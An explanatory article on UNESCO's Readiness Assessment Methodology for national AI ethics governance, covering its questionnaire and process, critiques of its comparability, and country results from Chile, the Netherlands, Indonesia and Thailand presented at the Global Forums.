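# UNESCO's AI readiness assessments and their results at the Global Forums on the Ethics of AI

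## How the readiness assessment works, and its launch in Prague in 2022

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and procedure that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses to assess how well prepared a country is to govern artificial intelligence ethically. A companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), is for evaluating a single AI system. Both are based on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's then 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. UNESCO launched the tools a year later in Prague, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and has reported on the country assessments at the later forums in Kranj, Bangkok and Riyadh.

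The Recommendation is not a binding treaty. Its preamble invites member states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out values, principles and eleven areas of policy, from data and health to gender and the environment. A ministry in a country with no data protection law and few computer scientists can do little with such a list. So in paragraph 49 UNESCO recognises that states "will be at different stages of readiness", calls readiness a "dynamic status", and undertakes to develop a methodology that helps "interested Member States" find their position at a given moment. No state has to undergo the assessment. In the same paragraph, UNESCO also commits to an Ethical Impact Assessment.

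### The launch in Prague

The one-day forum took place on 13 December 2022 at the Czernin Palace, the seat of the Czech foreign ministry. The Czech Republic then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The ministry's *The Czernin Palace hosted the Global Forum* lists two ministerial sessions and a series of expert roundtables on subjects such as gender bias, environmental protection and work with the private sector. Inria Chile, the Chilean centre of a French computing research institute, took part and names thirteen governments that sent representatives, including Chile, Indonesia, South Korea, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. The two keynote speakers were Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each of the new tools had its own roundtable.

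Jan Lipavský, the Czech foreign minister, called the Recommendation "an effective instrument that seeks to regulate the use of AI". That was a generous description of a voluntary text barely a year old, and the forum had no assessment results to support it. UNESCO published the full questionnaire in 2023 as the *Readiness Assessment Methodology*. In the foreword, Ramos wrote that UNESCO was by then working with "several countries" in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Europe.

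UNESCO's staff drafted the questionnaire from desk research. More than twenty outside experts then reviewed it in five sub-groups, one for each subject area. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (2024) lists earlier digital readiness frameworks from the OECD, the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union, Gartner and Cisco. UNESCO argues that the RAM differs from other readiness tools because it combines qualitative questions with numerical indicators.

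### What the questionnaire contains

The questionnaire opens with five general questions. Respondents state whether the government plans to carry out the Recommendation, through a national AI ethics commission or otherwise, and which sectors it has singled out for intervention. They also state whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service, which ministries are responsible for AI, and what the main obstacle to regulation is. UNESCO does not repeat the question about obstacles later, but it urges the team to name them throughout. The country report ends with a roadmap of recommendations on institutions, laws and training, and these need to differ depending on whether the obstacle is a shortage of money or a political one.

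Everything else falls under five dimensions. The table counts the main items in each and leaves out the sub-questions.

| Dimension | Subjects | Qualitative questions | Quantitative indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | AI strategy and regulation, data protection, data sharing, procurement, freedom of information, redress, online speech, officials' digital skills | 13 | 2 |
| Social and cultural | Diversity, gaps in internet use, public trust, environment, health, heritage and languages | 9 | 9 |
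| Scientific and educational | Research spending and output, AI ethics research, talent, schools, university courses | 5 | 26 |
| Economic | AI jobs and skills, company spending on AI, high-tech exports | 1 | 8 |
| Technical and infrastructural | Connectivity, electricity, standards, data centres, official statistics | 3 | 17 |

For most of the qualitative questions, the team first reports whether a law, policy or strategy exists. If one does, the team names it and gives a link; if not, the team reports whether one is being prepared. Sub-questions about the content follow, and the first is nearly always whether anyone has assessed the measure's efficacy.

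Item 2.2.4.1, on public purchasing of AI, is a typical example. The team first establishes whether the country has laws or policies on buying AI systems, or products and services with AI components. UNESCO suggests starting from a World Bank database on public procurement. If such rules exist, the team reports whether anyone has assessed their effectiveness, whether an AI purchase needs special approval, and whether the state keeps a list of certified vendors with AI-related provisions. If there is a list, the team also reports whether certification covers ethical as well as technical matters, whether it extends to the agents through whom AI reaches public systems, and whether it is mandatory. A government without procurement rules can learn from this item what such rules might contain, while one that already has them gets a description of them. The six sub-questions don't cover how often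 officials follow the procedure or what they have bought under it, although the team may add this detail.

The efficacy question has a similar gap. It establishes whether an evaluation exists, and where none does, the report can only record its absence. UNESCO says the sub-questions allow a "more nuanced assessment of their effectiveness", but this overstates what their wording can deliver. In the Recommendation, UNESCO was more careful and separated assessing readiness from testing whether policies work. Paragraph 131 lists the readiness methodology alongside a different method for evaluating the effectiveness and efficiency of AI ethics policies before and after the fact.

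Many of the numbers come from existing datasets, such as those of the International Telecommunication Union, the World Bank and the OECD. UNESCO can fill these in beforehand and let the country correct them. Besides obvious measures, such as the share of the population with electricity, the team records some less obvious ones. These are the number of Kaggle grandmasters per capita (the top rank on a website for data-science competitions), publications per capita at FAccT (an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing), and the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre.

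The first two are weak proxies. In many countries the count is likely to be zero or a handful, so one researcher can double the per-capita figure by publishing a second paper or reduce it to zero by emigrating. A state with half a million inhabitants and one grandmaster has two per million, twice the rate of a state with sixty million inhabitants and sixty grandmasters. FAccT is also only one venue, though a separate indicator covers publications on AI ethics in general. Distance to a data centre is a firmer measure, but it doesn't show who may use the machines or at what price. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, raise the same problem with commercial cloud regions, since their presence in a country doesn't show the price or scale of the AI chips available there.

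The datasets also vary in coverage. The OECD's observatory of AI policy, which UNESCO recommends as a source for policy questions, held initiatives from 69 countries and territories, while a World Bank dataset on government technology covered 199 countries. When a dataset leaves a country out, UNESCO lets the team use local figures "even if not fully comparable". This is sensible for a diagnosis, since a rough local figure is more useful than none, but it makes the reports of different countries harder to compare.

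The questionnaire is also dated. UNESCO launched the RAM two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no item mentions generative AI. In a submission to a United Nations commission, UNESCO (2025) reported that it was refining the methodology.

### From the choice of a country to the roadmap

UNESCO describes the process in an annex for its field offices, as an example that each country can adapt. UNESCO first chooses a country, either in consultation with its field offices and headquarters or at a government's request.

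Two pieces of work then run in parallel. UNESCO seeks backing from senior politicians, so that the people on the ground can get into the relevant agencies, and it sets up a National Stakeholder Team to lead the assessment. Ideally the team brings together:

- a specialist from UNESCO's regional office and a member of the country's National Commission for UNESCO
- an official from the ministry in charge of AI or digital governance, and officials from other ministries such as education and research
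- academics, if possible from law, public policy, economics and computer science
- representatives of civil society and of business

A local consultant or partner organisation may coordinate the team and combine its contributions. If funds are short, one consultant can serve several countries. A staff member at UNESCO's headquarters supports the work, and an international expert in AI ethics can join if the team needs one.

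Next, at the national launch event, politicians publicly show their support, UNESCO trains the team to use the RAM, and the participants agree on an action plan with milestones. Halfway through, the team may hold a workshop to identify what is missing. UNESCO expects some data to be hard to obtain and suggests going back to the senior officials at this point. At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider circle for comment, and UNESCO introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment as a possible next step. The final report goes to stakeholders in the country and onto UNESCO's online observatory of AI ethics. It includes the roadmap, which UNESCO designs in consultation with the government to reflect the country's priorities.

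A government can later repeat the assessment to track its progress on the roadmap. UNESCO keeps the documents from the first round for that purpose.

Much of this plan is optional. A consultant "could be hired", a mid-term workshop "could be held", and UNESCO adapts the plan to "the budget available". According to UNESCO, the Patrick McGovern Foundation, the government of Japan and the European Commission pay part of the cost. According to *RAM Methodology*, an article on indicelatam.cl, a Latin American website about AI, public officials fill in the questionnaire, and workshops collect further information from companies and civil society. In Chile, a consulting firm under contract to UNESCO ran the process together with the science ministry.

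### A government that helps to assess itself

Officials therefore supply many of the answers about their own government, and ministries hold several seats on the team that leads the work. This is awkward for some questions, since an official who answers "no" to the general question about whether citizens are told of automated decisions is admitting this on the state's behalf.

Officials are still worth involving because they know which bills are in draft, can open files that an outsider might wait months for, and will have to carry out the roadmap. A government that has helped write its recommendations also has less excuse for ignoring them, though it may have weakened them first.

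The independent consultant and the mixed team are the safeguards against this, but UNESCO is inconsistent about how much authority the consultant has. In the background chapter of the 2023 document, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment and the National Stakeholder Team supports it. In the annex, the team leads, and the consultant is an optional coordinator. A consultant who conducts the assessment has more freedom to report a finding that a ministry dislikes than one who consolidates other people's contributions. A contract with UNESCO, as in Chile, at least means that the ministry does not pay the consultant.

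The academics and the members from civil society and business bring knowledge that officials lack, and they can contest an official's answer before it reaches the draft. People outside the team get a chance to do the same at the concluding workshop. How useful this is depends on who gets invited. In paragraph 132 of the Recommendation, UNESCO wants monitoring and evaluation to include "vulnerable people or people in vulnerable situations", but the annex reserves no place for them beyond the general seats for civil society. The annex also has no rule for settling disagreements within the team, no provision for dissenting notes, and no deadline for publishing the report.

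### Comparison without a ranking

UNESCO writes in the background chapter that its aim "is not to rank countries against each other". In the foreword to the same document, Ramos promises "comparative information for countries to learn from each other", and UNESCO adds elsewhere in the document that comparison on specific topics "might be envisaged". These positions are compatible as long as countries are compared only on single topics and not by a total score. The questionnaire is consistent with this, since it has no scoring key or weights. On freedom of information, UNESCO tells teams to leave out the country's rating in an existing index and report only whether a law exists. However, one of the education indicators is the country's place in a data-science ranking by the online-course company Coursera.

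It is harder to say whether the answers are uniform enough to compare, even on single topics. Prabhakar and colleagues classify the RAM as "a diagnostic country process rather than a fixed rubric" for comparing policy portfolios. They define a portfolio as all the laws, strategies, budgets and official guidance that a country has adopted by a stated date. Their own method shows what they think the RAM lacks. An evaluator freezes the list of documents at a cutoff date, cites a provision for every judgement, and marks each sub-criterion from 1 (no provision found) to 5 (fully specified). If the search cannot settle whether a provision exists, the item gets no mark, so that poor documentation is not mistaken for poor governance. The marks feed into five categories, each worth 20% of the total by default.

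A RAM team, by contrast, may leave questions unanswered if it has enough material for each category, and may add whatever detail seems useful. Two reports can therefore differ because the countries differ, or because one team had better data and more time.

The criticism is fair, but only of the RAM as a tool for comparing countries. Prabhakar and colleagues accept that its purpose is national diagnosis and policy dialogue, and that a readiness assessment and a score for policy texts "answer different questions". UNESCO would probably agree, since it called the RAM "a diagnostic tool" in the 2025 submission. Its stated reasons for the loose design follow from paragraph 49. States start from different positions, so each assessment has to fit the country's circumstances and show UNESCO what kind of help to offer there. UNESCO also hopes that the evidence will prompt governments to invest in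 weak areas and collect data they lack. It does not mention what may be the best argument for the no-ranking rule, which is that the assessment relies on officials' answers, and a government that expects to be ranked has a motive to make its answers look better.

A fixed rubric would make UNESCO's country reports easier to compare, but neither a rubric nor a ranking would show whether a law works. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) ranks countries and covers 135 countries and jurisdictions with 38 indicators. It acknowledges that scores and rankings "necessarily reduce complex institutional, legal, and social realities" to summary measures, and that it does not directly assess whether policies achieve their aims. It also notes that differences in what governments publish may affect how much evidence researchers can find.

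The lack of a common measure shows when UNESCO generalises across the reports. In 2025 it drew a lesson from each of the five dimensions, such as a "consistent trend" of unclear rules on data sharing. It illustrated each lesson with a single country and did not say how many reports supported it. A reader can accept these lessons as plausible, but cannot tell from them how common a problem is.

The design is better suited to comparing a country with its own past. A second team could review the same laws and datasets and check the promises in the first roadmap. The government would have to volunteer for another assessment, and the team would have to keep to the same questions and datasets even though it would be free to change them.

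## The first enrolments and country reports, and the Kranj forum of 2024

In July 2023, the month it published the questionnaire, UNESCO announced that 50 countries were working with it on the assessment that year. The announcement, as carried by ITEdgeNews (2023), names 27 of them: 15 in Africa, 9 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and India, the Maldives and Timor-Leste. Media India Group's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy* (2023) has the higher figure of "over 50" in its headline. Both figures are counts of enrolled countries at any stage of the process, and none of these countries had yet published a report.

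UNESCO named the European Commission, Japan, the McGovern Foundation and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, as funders. The Commission had just signed a €4 million agreement to help the least developed countries write national legislation, according to ArtDependence's *AI : Partnership Between UNESCO and the EU* (2023). UNESCO's 2025 submission breaks the work down by project. McGovern paid for assessments in four countries, then five more, then another six. Japan paid for six pilots, twelve more assessments and later another six, with a focus on Africa and small island states. The Commission's project covers 18 countries and includes the Ethical Impact Assessment. The total is 57 countries if none appears twice, although some of the work dates from after 2024. The donors' priorities probably explain much of the list of countries, none of which is European.

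UNESCO also promised a report, due within weeks, on the lessons learnt in preparing the RAM. Its results were to inform the next Global Forum. No published version has come to light, and the Slovenian government's news reports on the forum do not mention one. In 2025 UNESCO listed a "cross-cutting synthesis of completed assessments" among the tasks of the third McGovern project, which was still running. That synthesis is a different document, since it depends on finished country reports.

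### The forum in Kranj

The second Global Forum took place on 5 and 6 February 2024 at Brdo pri Kranju in Slovenia. More than 600 people from almost 70 countries took part, according to GOV.SI's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first morning covered the two UNESCO tools. Representatives of Senegal, Chile, Vietnam, Jamaica, Oman, the United States, Estonia, Greece and Mexico described their countries' readiness in one panel. Another panel followed with representatives of Gabon, Uruguay, the Dominican Republic, Lithuania, Romania, the Maldives and, again, Mexico.

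Few findings from these panels are on record. The fullest account is *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024), by Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation. It reports that three members of Jamaica's working body were under 30, that Romania's prime minister had an AI adviser whom companies could also consult, and that Estonia's digital ambassador wanted people to consent to the reuse of their data. These remarks concern national policy and are not results on any of the RAM's five dimensions. Chile had a finished report to present, but the ministry's account includes nothing from it. The ministry's *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* (2024) reports, without naming a country, that panellists on the second day discussed how civil society contributes evidence to the assessments.

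The reported number of countries had barely changed since July, but descriptions of what those countries were doing varied. Before the forum, UNESCO announced that more than 50 states "have used" its tools and expertise to assess their preparedness, in a text carried by ITEdgeNews as *UNESCO's Global Forum on Artificial Intelligence*. This overstated their progress, since most of them were still working on their assessments. During the forum, UNESCO wrote in the press release *AI Ethics* that more than 50 countries were engaged in implementing the Recommendation, which can include many activities besides a RAM. The Slovenian ministry put the number of RAM participants at around 50, including Slovenia, and added that another 150 would join in the near future. The second figure cannot be right, because the total would be about 200 and UNESCO has only 194 member states.

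The press release was mainly about business. Eight organisations, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Salesforce, signed a commitment to apply the Recommendation, which includes testing AI systems before release.

UNESCO also presented its online observatory, which it runs with Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the International Telecommunication Union. In July 2023, UNESCO had expected to unveil the site within weeks. The observatory holds the country reports, profiles of national AI policy and a collection of research and good practice. According to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's page *Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory*, the site also offers global statistics on AI incidents, investment and patents.

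Enrolment rose slowly over the rest of the year. Slides posted by the Asian Development Bank (ADB), apparently from September 2024, give a count of 58 countries.

### How Chile carried out the assessment

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM. The process took less than a year. The consulting firm Foresight ran it with the science ministry and drafted UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) with McGovern funding.

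indicelatam.cl counts four phases, while the country report has three stages: a diagnosis, a roadmap developed with stakeholders, and policy recommendations. The sequence of work is clear enough. A commission of several ministries answered the questionnaire. In June and July 2023 the ministry and UNESCO held workshops in six regions, which more than 200 people attended, and online sessions with over 100 experts. Participants imagined Chile in 2050 and worked backwards to what the country would have to do now to reach the good scenarios and avoid the bad ones. Foresight then used the questionnaire and the workshops to draft recommendations, which the ministries reviewed.

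The workshops covered work, democracy, government, regulation, the environment, and the use of AI in health, education and security. Participants hoped AI would raise productivity and shorten waiting lists in public hospitals. They worried about surveillance, about jobs disappearing faster than people can retrain, and about dependence on a few foreign companies. The questionnaire alone would not have captured these concerns, because most of its indicators measure capacity.

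### What the Chilean report contains

The table gives the main results on each dimension.

| Dimension | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | National AI policy since 2021, with 185 initiatives and a budget of about US$32 million; strong freedom-of-information law | Data protection law from 1999; no single authority to enforce it; no rules on redress for harm from AI |
| Social and cultural | Practically no gender gap in internet use; 63% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products | High-speed fixed internet access of 69.5% in cities and 10.1% in rural areas; no specific policy on AI's environmental impact |
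| Scientific and educational | Ten master's programmes and one doctoral programme in AI and data science | Research and development spending of 0.34% of GDP in 2020, low for an OECD country; six AI patents first filed in Chile |
| Economic | AI hiring index 5% above its 2016 level | AI talent concentration of 0.93% among men and 0.43% among women; no figures on job advertisements that ask for AI skills |
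| Technical and infrastructural | Electricity for the whole population; 97% coverage with 4G or 5G | 15 data centres, 11 of them in Santiago; 0.8 per million inhabitants, against 5.5 in Luxembourg |

Experts gave nine answers to the general question about obstacles. They said that lawmaking is slow, ministries struggle to agree on priorities, money is short, and a four-year presidential term makes long-term policies hard to sustain. They also pointed to the outdated data protection law. Congress had approved only four of sixty proposed amendments to it since 1999, and a bill to replace it was in its final stages.

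The questionnaire covers public purchasing. Chile had no law on buying AI systems, required no special approval for such purchases and kept no list of certified vendors. Its procurement agency, ChileCompra, had issued standard bidding terms for algorithm and AI projects in December 2022, but nobody had yet evaluated them. An earlier passage in the report mentions a "binding norm" on the same subject, but the procurement chapter treats the document as a guideline, a difference that matters considerably to suppliers and public officials.

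For recent measures, including the gender equality policy for science and the plan to close the digital divide, the usual answer to the question about efficacy is "not evaluated". The question could be answered for two measures because they had already been studied. Chile had reviewed its freedom-of-information law in 2016 and 2018, and the first review found that officials and users had a generally positive view of it. The government's budget office had also studied a programme that gave pupils laptops, and found no evidence that it improved their marks, attendance or use of technology for study.

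Some of the numbers are unreliable. The OECD counted 13,627 Chilean publications on AI between 2012 and 2022, but Chile's national AI centre counted only 4,103, even with part of 2023 included. Both used the same database but labelled papers differently. Publication rates are therefore hard to compare between countries unless every team uses the same source. The report also expresses Chile's single Kaggle grandmaster as 0.00000005 per inhabitant. Its text places Chile 72nd of 102 countries in data science on Coursera's ranking, but the accompanying table gives 72nd as Chile's overall rank.

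This doesn't weaken the main diagnosis. There is firmer evidence of the weak data protection law, the rural gap and the low research spending, and these problems call for different remedies.

### The roadmap

The report ends with twenty recommendations: five on regulation, six on institutions and nine on training and other capacities. Each comes with a responsible ministry or agency and a timeframe between 2023 and 2026, so a later team could check whether the work was done. Among the most important are these:

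- pass the data protection and cybersecurity bills
- set up a specialised body to monitor AI and propose better rules
- create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision
- help municipalities write their own AI strategies
- update the national AI policy to include the principles of the Recommendation
- prepare retraining plans for workers whom automation displaces

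The report sets its priorities less carefully than its timetable. It gives early assessment of the national AI policy a low priority, even though the diagnosis had repeatedly shown that Chile did not know whether its measures worked. Ethical rules for public purchasing appear in a list of ten priority items but have only medium priority in the full table. On data centres, Foresight recommends both simpler permits to attract investment and, in the same item, a working group on AI's environmental impact. It does not say which should come first, though workshop participants had raised concerns about the energy use of large models.

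### What Chile did next

On 2 May 2024 the government presented an updated national AI policy, a new action plan and an AI bill. The bill sorts AI systems into four levels, from unacceptable risk to no evident risk, and combines regulation with self-regulation. UNESCO (2024) described these steps as "following" its recommendations. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister, said the update had incorporated the results of the RAM, which had been key to identifying gaps in governance. She also told indicelatam.cl that the assessment had helped focus the work on cultural and social impacts and that its findings had gone into the bill.

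However, both projects had begun before the report came out. The country report describes the policy update as under way and due by the end of 2023, with changes only to the part on ethics and regulation. Foresight Consulting (2024) describes its job as gathering information for the RAM and generating insights for the update, so the assessment was meant from the start to inform a revision that the government wanted anyway. José Guridi, a co-founder of the firm, told indicelatam.cl that the assessment and the update had coincided.

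A group of parliamentarians had also introduced an AI bill in April 2023, two months before the workshops. According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the bill drew on the European Union's AI Act and would create a national AI commission. Soon after the Kranj forum, Etcheverry said in UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers* (2024) that she hoped to send a government bill to Congress in March. She credited UNESCO's Recommendation with helping Chile think critically about AI and regulation, but did not mention the RAM. She also said the government had already instructed its agencies on responsible use of AI, which the roadmap had recommended for the first half of 2024.

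The minister's statements are good evidence that the assessment influenced the content of Chile's new policy and bill, though she, UNESCO and Foresight all had reasons to present the project as a success. Saying that the assessment caused either one would go too far. indicelatam.cl's report that the updated policy incorporated all the RAM's recommendations is hard to believe, because some of them required Congress to pass laws and one was for the national standards institute to join international committees.

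CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that Congress later combined the government's bill with the one from 2023 and moved it to the Senate. CADE mentions UNESCO's and the OECD's recommendations among its sources. The OECD's entry on the *Bill Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), updated in May 2026, still describes it as a bill. In March 2026 ChileCompra, the public procurement agency, revised its directive on data science and AI projects. The summary in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* attributes the revision to a reform of the procurement law. The roadmap had recommended using that reform to add ethical principles, but the summary does not mention the RAM.

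### Senegal and the Netherlands

Other reports followed slowly. In mid-2024, 14 Latin American countries were carrying out the RAM. The reports on Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were then expected within months, according to indicelatam.cl.

Senegal was in the first McGovern project with Chile, Brazil and Morocco, as UNESCO noted when it launched the Chilean report. In the 2025 submission, UNESCO summarises two of Senegal's problems. Women made up fewer than 30% of science and technology students, and AI farming tools and environmental models that relied only on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in the countryside and in local languages. UNESCO does not name the tools or explain how anyone tested them, so the second point is more useful as a warning than as a measurement. Chile had a related problem, as the state offered no data for training AI in indigenous languages.

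The Netherlands was the first European country to complete a report. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, carried out the assessment for two ministries. TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* says that over 60 countries were then preparing reports, which suggests it dates from autumn 2024 at the earliest. TNO highlights robust legislation and a central register of the algorithms that public bodies use, which it believes strengthens public trust. Unlike in Chile, the ministries commissioned the assessment themselves, so the evidence for the favourable result deserves a closer look. The phrase "scores well" is TNO's own, since the RAM gives no scores.

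## Results at the Bangkok forum of 2025 and the Riyadh forum of 2026

The third Global Forum took place in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. UNESCO said in an advance notice, carried by GCED Clearinghouse, that the RAM and its outcomes in over 60 countries would frame the discussions. At the opening, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said the tool was "currently being implemented in over 70 countries", including seven of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics*. The Nation's *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025) gives the same figures.

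Tasyarani (2025), in *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says*, still gave the older figure of 60 countries that same week, after interviewing Irakli Khodeli, the head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit. UNESCO had used that figure in October 2024, so it was probably out of date. Both the older and newer figures are counts of enrolled countries.

Attendance figures vary too. ASPBAE, a network of adult-education organisations in Asia and the Pacific, reports over 1,200 participants from 88 countries. The Thai organisers' press release, IPST's *H.E. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional Leader in Ethical AI* (2025), gives the number of countries as 104. The governments of the United States and China sent no delegations, and OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek did not attend either, according to *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*,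 a South China Morning Post article in The Star. UNESCO had paid for the newspaper's trip, which makes this unflattering detail more credible. An American representative had sat on the readiness panel at the earlier forum in Kranj.

These absences did little harm to the RAM itself, which covers what a government can do at home, but they limited what the forum could do with the results. For example, participants in Chile's workshops had worried about dependence on a few foreign companies, a problem that a government cannot resolve with its own laws and training courses alone.

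The RAM had its own plenary session, moderated by Maki Katsuno-Hayashikawa, the director of UNESCO's office in Jakarta. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, UNESCO lists "global peer review" at the Bangkok forum as one of the ways it makes the assessments transparent and accountable. Published accounts of the session describe governments presenting their experience, but do not mention reviewers, criteria or comments on a draft. Khodeli's description in the South China Morning Post, "a workshop for members to exchange notes", is probably closer to what happened.

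### What Indonesia presented

Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, spoke in that plenary. According to ANTARA (2025), the Indonesian news agency, he presented key findings from the national assessment, but the agency reports mostly on the process and Indonesia's wishes for the future. Patria said workshops in Jakarta, Aceh, Balikpapan and Makassar had produced a shared understanding of people's needs. Indonesia also called for education in AI ethics, public engagement, and separate policies on health care, education and bureaucratic reform.

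The main results are in UNESCO's (2024) summary of the country report, published when the assessment was complete. More than 500 people in five regions took part. Participants in rural areas were mainly concerned about jobs, while those in cities stressed responsible use. Awareness that AI can reinforce bias was relatively low, despite the country's many ethnic groups, and AI research had less funding than in neighbouring countries. UNESCO recommended regulation, a national AI agency to coordinate policy, and better access to training and infrastructure for researchers and startups outside the capital.

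Patria's call for education and public engagement fits the finding on bias. ANTARA's account of his speech does not mention the fears about jobs, the shortage of research money or the proposed agency, which would presumably take over some coordination from ministries like his. ANTARA may have cut these points from a longer speech.

Patria's most distinctive point was his criticism that the RAM concentrates on adopting technology. He argued that Indonesia should also evaluate its readiness for "digital technology sovereignty", an idea he offered as a complement to the assessment. UNESCO's summary contains nothing comparable. He was partly right, since the questionnaire covers the distance to the nearest data centre but not who controls it. However, the legal dimension has more qualitative questions than any other, so adoption is hardly the RAM's main subject.

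ANTARA also reported Patria saying at the forum that Indonesia had integrated UNESCO's principles "into real policy formulation and governance". This claim is stronger than the assessment supports. In its summary of the country report, UNESCO was still recommending that Indonesia develop regulations, building on an existing circular letter.

Khodeli gave some of the figures that are missing from the accounts of Patria's speech. Indonesia had 0.842 female internet users for every male user. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 12.39% of women graduated, against 26.91% of men (presumably as shares of all graduates of each sex). The country would also need 9 million more tech workers by 2030.

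That shortage matches the government's target of producing 9 million "digital talents" by 2030, as reported in VietnamPlus' *Indonesia promotes regional and international cooperation in AI development*. The two numbers seem to come from the same estimate, so the assessment does not independently confirm that the target is the right size.

### Thailand's preliminary results

Azoulay told the forum that she expected "fascinating preliminary assessment results" from Thailand, the host country. Little is on record about what Thai speakers then presented. Prasert Chandraruangthong, the digital minister, said Thailand had used the RAM to examine its infrastructure, data governance and human capacity, and that the results would guide investment and policy.

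The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), which had helped with the assessment, posted a short summary of the findings online on 26 June, during the forum. TDRI's *Thailand AI Readiness Assessment Report 2025* (2025) lists a lack of AI-specific laws, a shortage of 80,000 AI professionals, barriers to digital access for vulnerable groups, and the limited quality of the government's datasets, which number over 28,000. It also recommends ethical oversight, facilities for testing AI and better coordination.

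The full country report is UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). A state research centre for electronics and computing led the assessment, the European Union paid for it, and the team consulted more than 30 institutions. The table gives the main results.

| Dimension | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | National AI strategy for 2022–2027; data protection act of 2019; digital platforms must disclose key parameters of their algorithms | No AI-specific law; no explicit right to object to automated decisions; no required ethical screening of AI that the state buys |
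| Social and cultural | National commitments to gender equality and digital inclusion | Most government AI tools work in Central Thai; no duty to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision |
| Scientific and educational | 29% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022 | Research and development spending of 1.21% of GDP; technical staff make up 0.5% of civil servants |
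| Economic | High-tech goods account for 16.7% of exports; 18% of firms use AI | Estimated shortage of 80,000 AI professionals |
| Technical and infrastructural | More than 89% of people use the internet; small gap between city and countryside | 0.59 certified data centres per million people, most of them in Bangkok; no framework for testing or certifying AI |

TDRI's summary agrees with the country report on the missing laws, the talent shortage and the need for testing, but it is misleading on vulnerable groups. Its reference to "persistent digital access barriers" in rural communities suggests missing internet connections, yet the country report's figures show that Thailand is well connected, with only small differences between regions. Most of the barriers the country report describes affect people who are already online, such as public services that work only in the majority language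 and interfaces that require good eyesight and fluent reading. Translation and better design would help these people more than expanding internet coverage.

Some of the evidence in the country report is weak. In the survey, 18% of firms use AI and another 74% are "actively preparing" to do so. The total of 92% is so high that the survey probably reached mostly firms interested in AI.

The team also tried to answer the RAM's question about efficacy, which Chile's report had usually marked "not evaluated". For the data protection act, the team used the regulator's statistics, which showed complaints rising from 204 to 616 in a year and data breach notifications from 175 to 355. The team took this as a possible sign of growing public awareness, but more breaches would also have produced the increase. In a more informative survey from the same chapter, 87.8% of people had heard of the act, but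 only 3.72% had a strong understanding of it.

The roadmap makes 22 recommendations in six areas, including a risk assessment framework, a guideline for buying AI, a national governance centre, and a rise in research and development spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2030, about twice the current share. Another recommendation is a proper system for monitoring and evaluating the national AI strategy, because the government's annual report covers the strategy's achievements but does not analyse in detail its limitations or the problems in carrying it out.

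During the forum, Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra launched an AI Governance Practice Centre, and she and Azoulay agreed that it would become UNESCO's regional partner for the Recommendation. The centre resembles the governance centre in the roadmap, but the country report refers to an existing AI Governance Center and a related project. The launch is therefore weak evidence that the assessment changed policy. Paetongtarn also announced a tool for tracking how member states carry out the Recommendation, according to The Nation's *Thailand unveils AI ethics centre, pledges major investment at UNESCO forum* (2025).

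### How many countries have finished

Indonesia shows why enrolment, completion of the work and publication need separate dates. UNESCO announced in October 2024 that the assessment was complete, but invited stakeholders were still reviewing the country report. UNESCO released the report in February 2025, in the week of the Paris AI summit, according to The Jakarta Post's *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia* (2025).

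UNESCO's 2025 submission again lists over 70 enrolled countries and mentions 28 assessments in Africa, but gives no total for published reports. No later official total is known, so a count has to start from individual announcements.

Readiness assessment reports exist for Chile, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Thailand. Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), a register based on research up to 10 September 2026, adds Ghana, Ukraine, Colombia, the Philippines and Nigeria. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) dates the Bangladesh report to November 2025, and OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) lists one for Cambodia. India's report was released at its AI summit in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*.

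Saudi Arabia and Bahrain also have reports, covered in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia praised by UNESCO for achievements in artificial intelligence* and MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness*. El Salvador presented its report in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

| Status by September 2026 | Countries | Number |
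|---|---|---|
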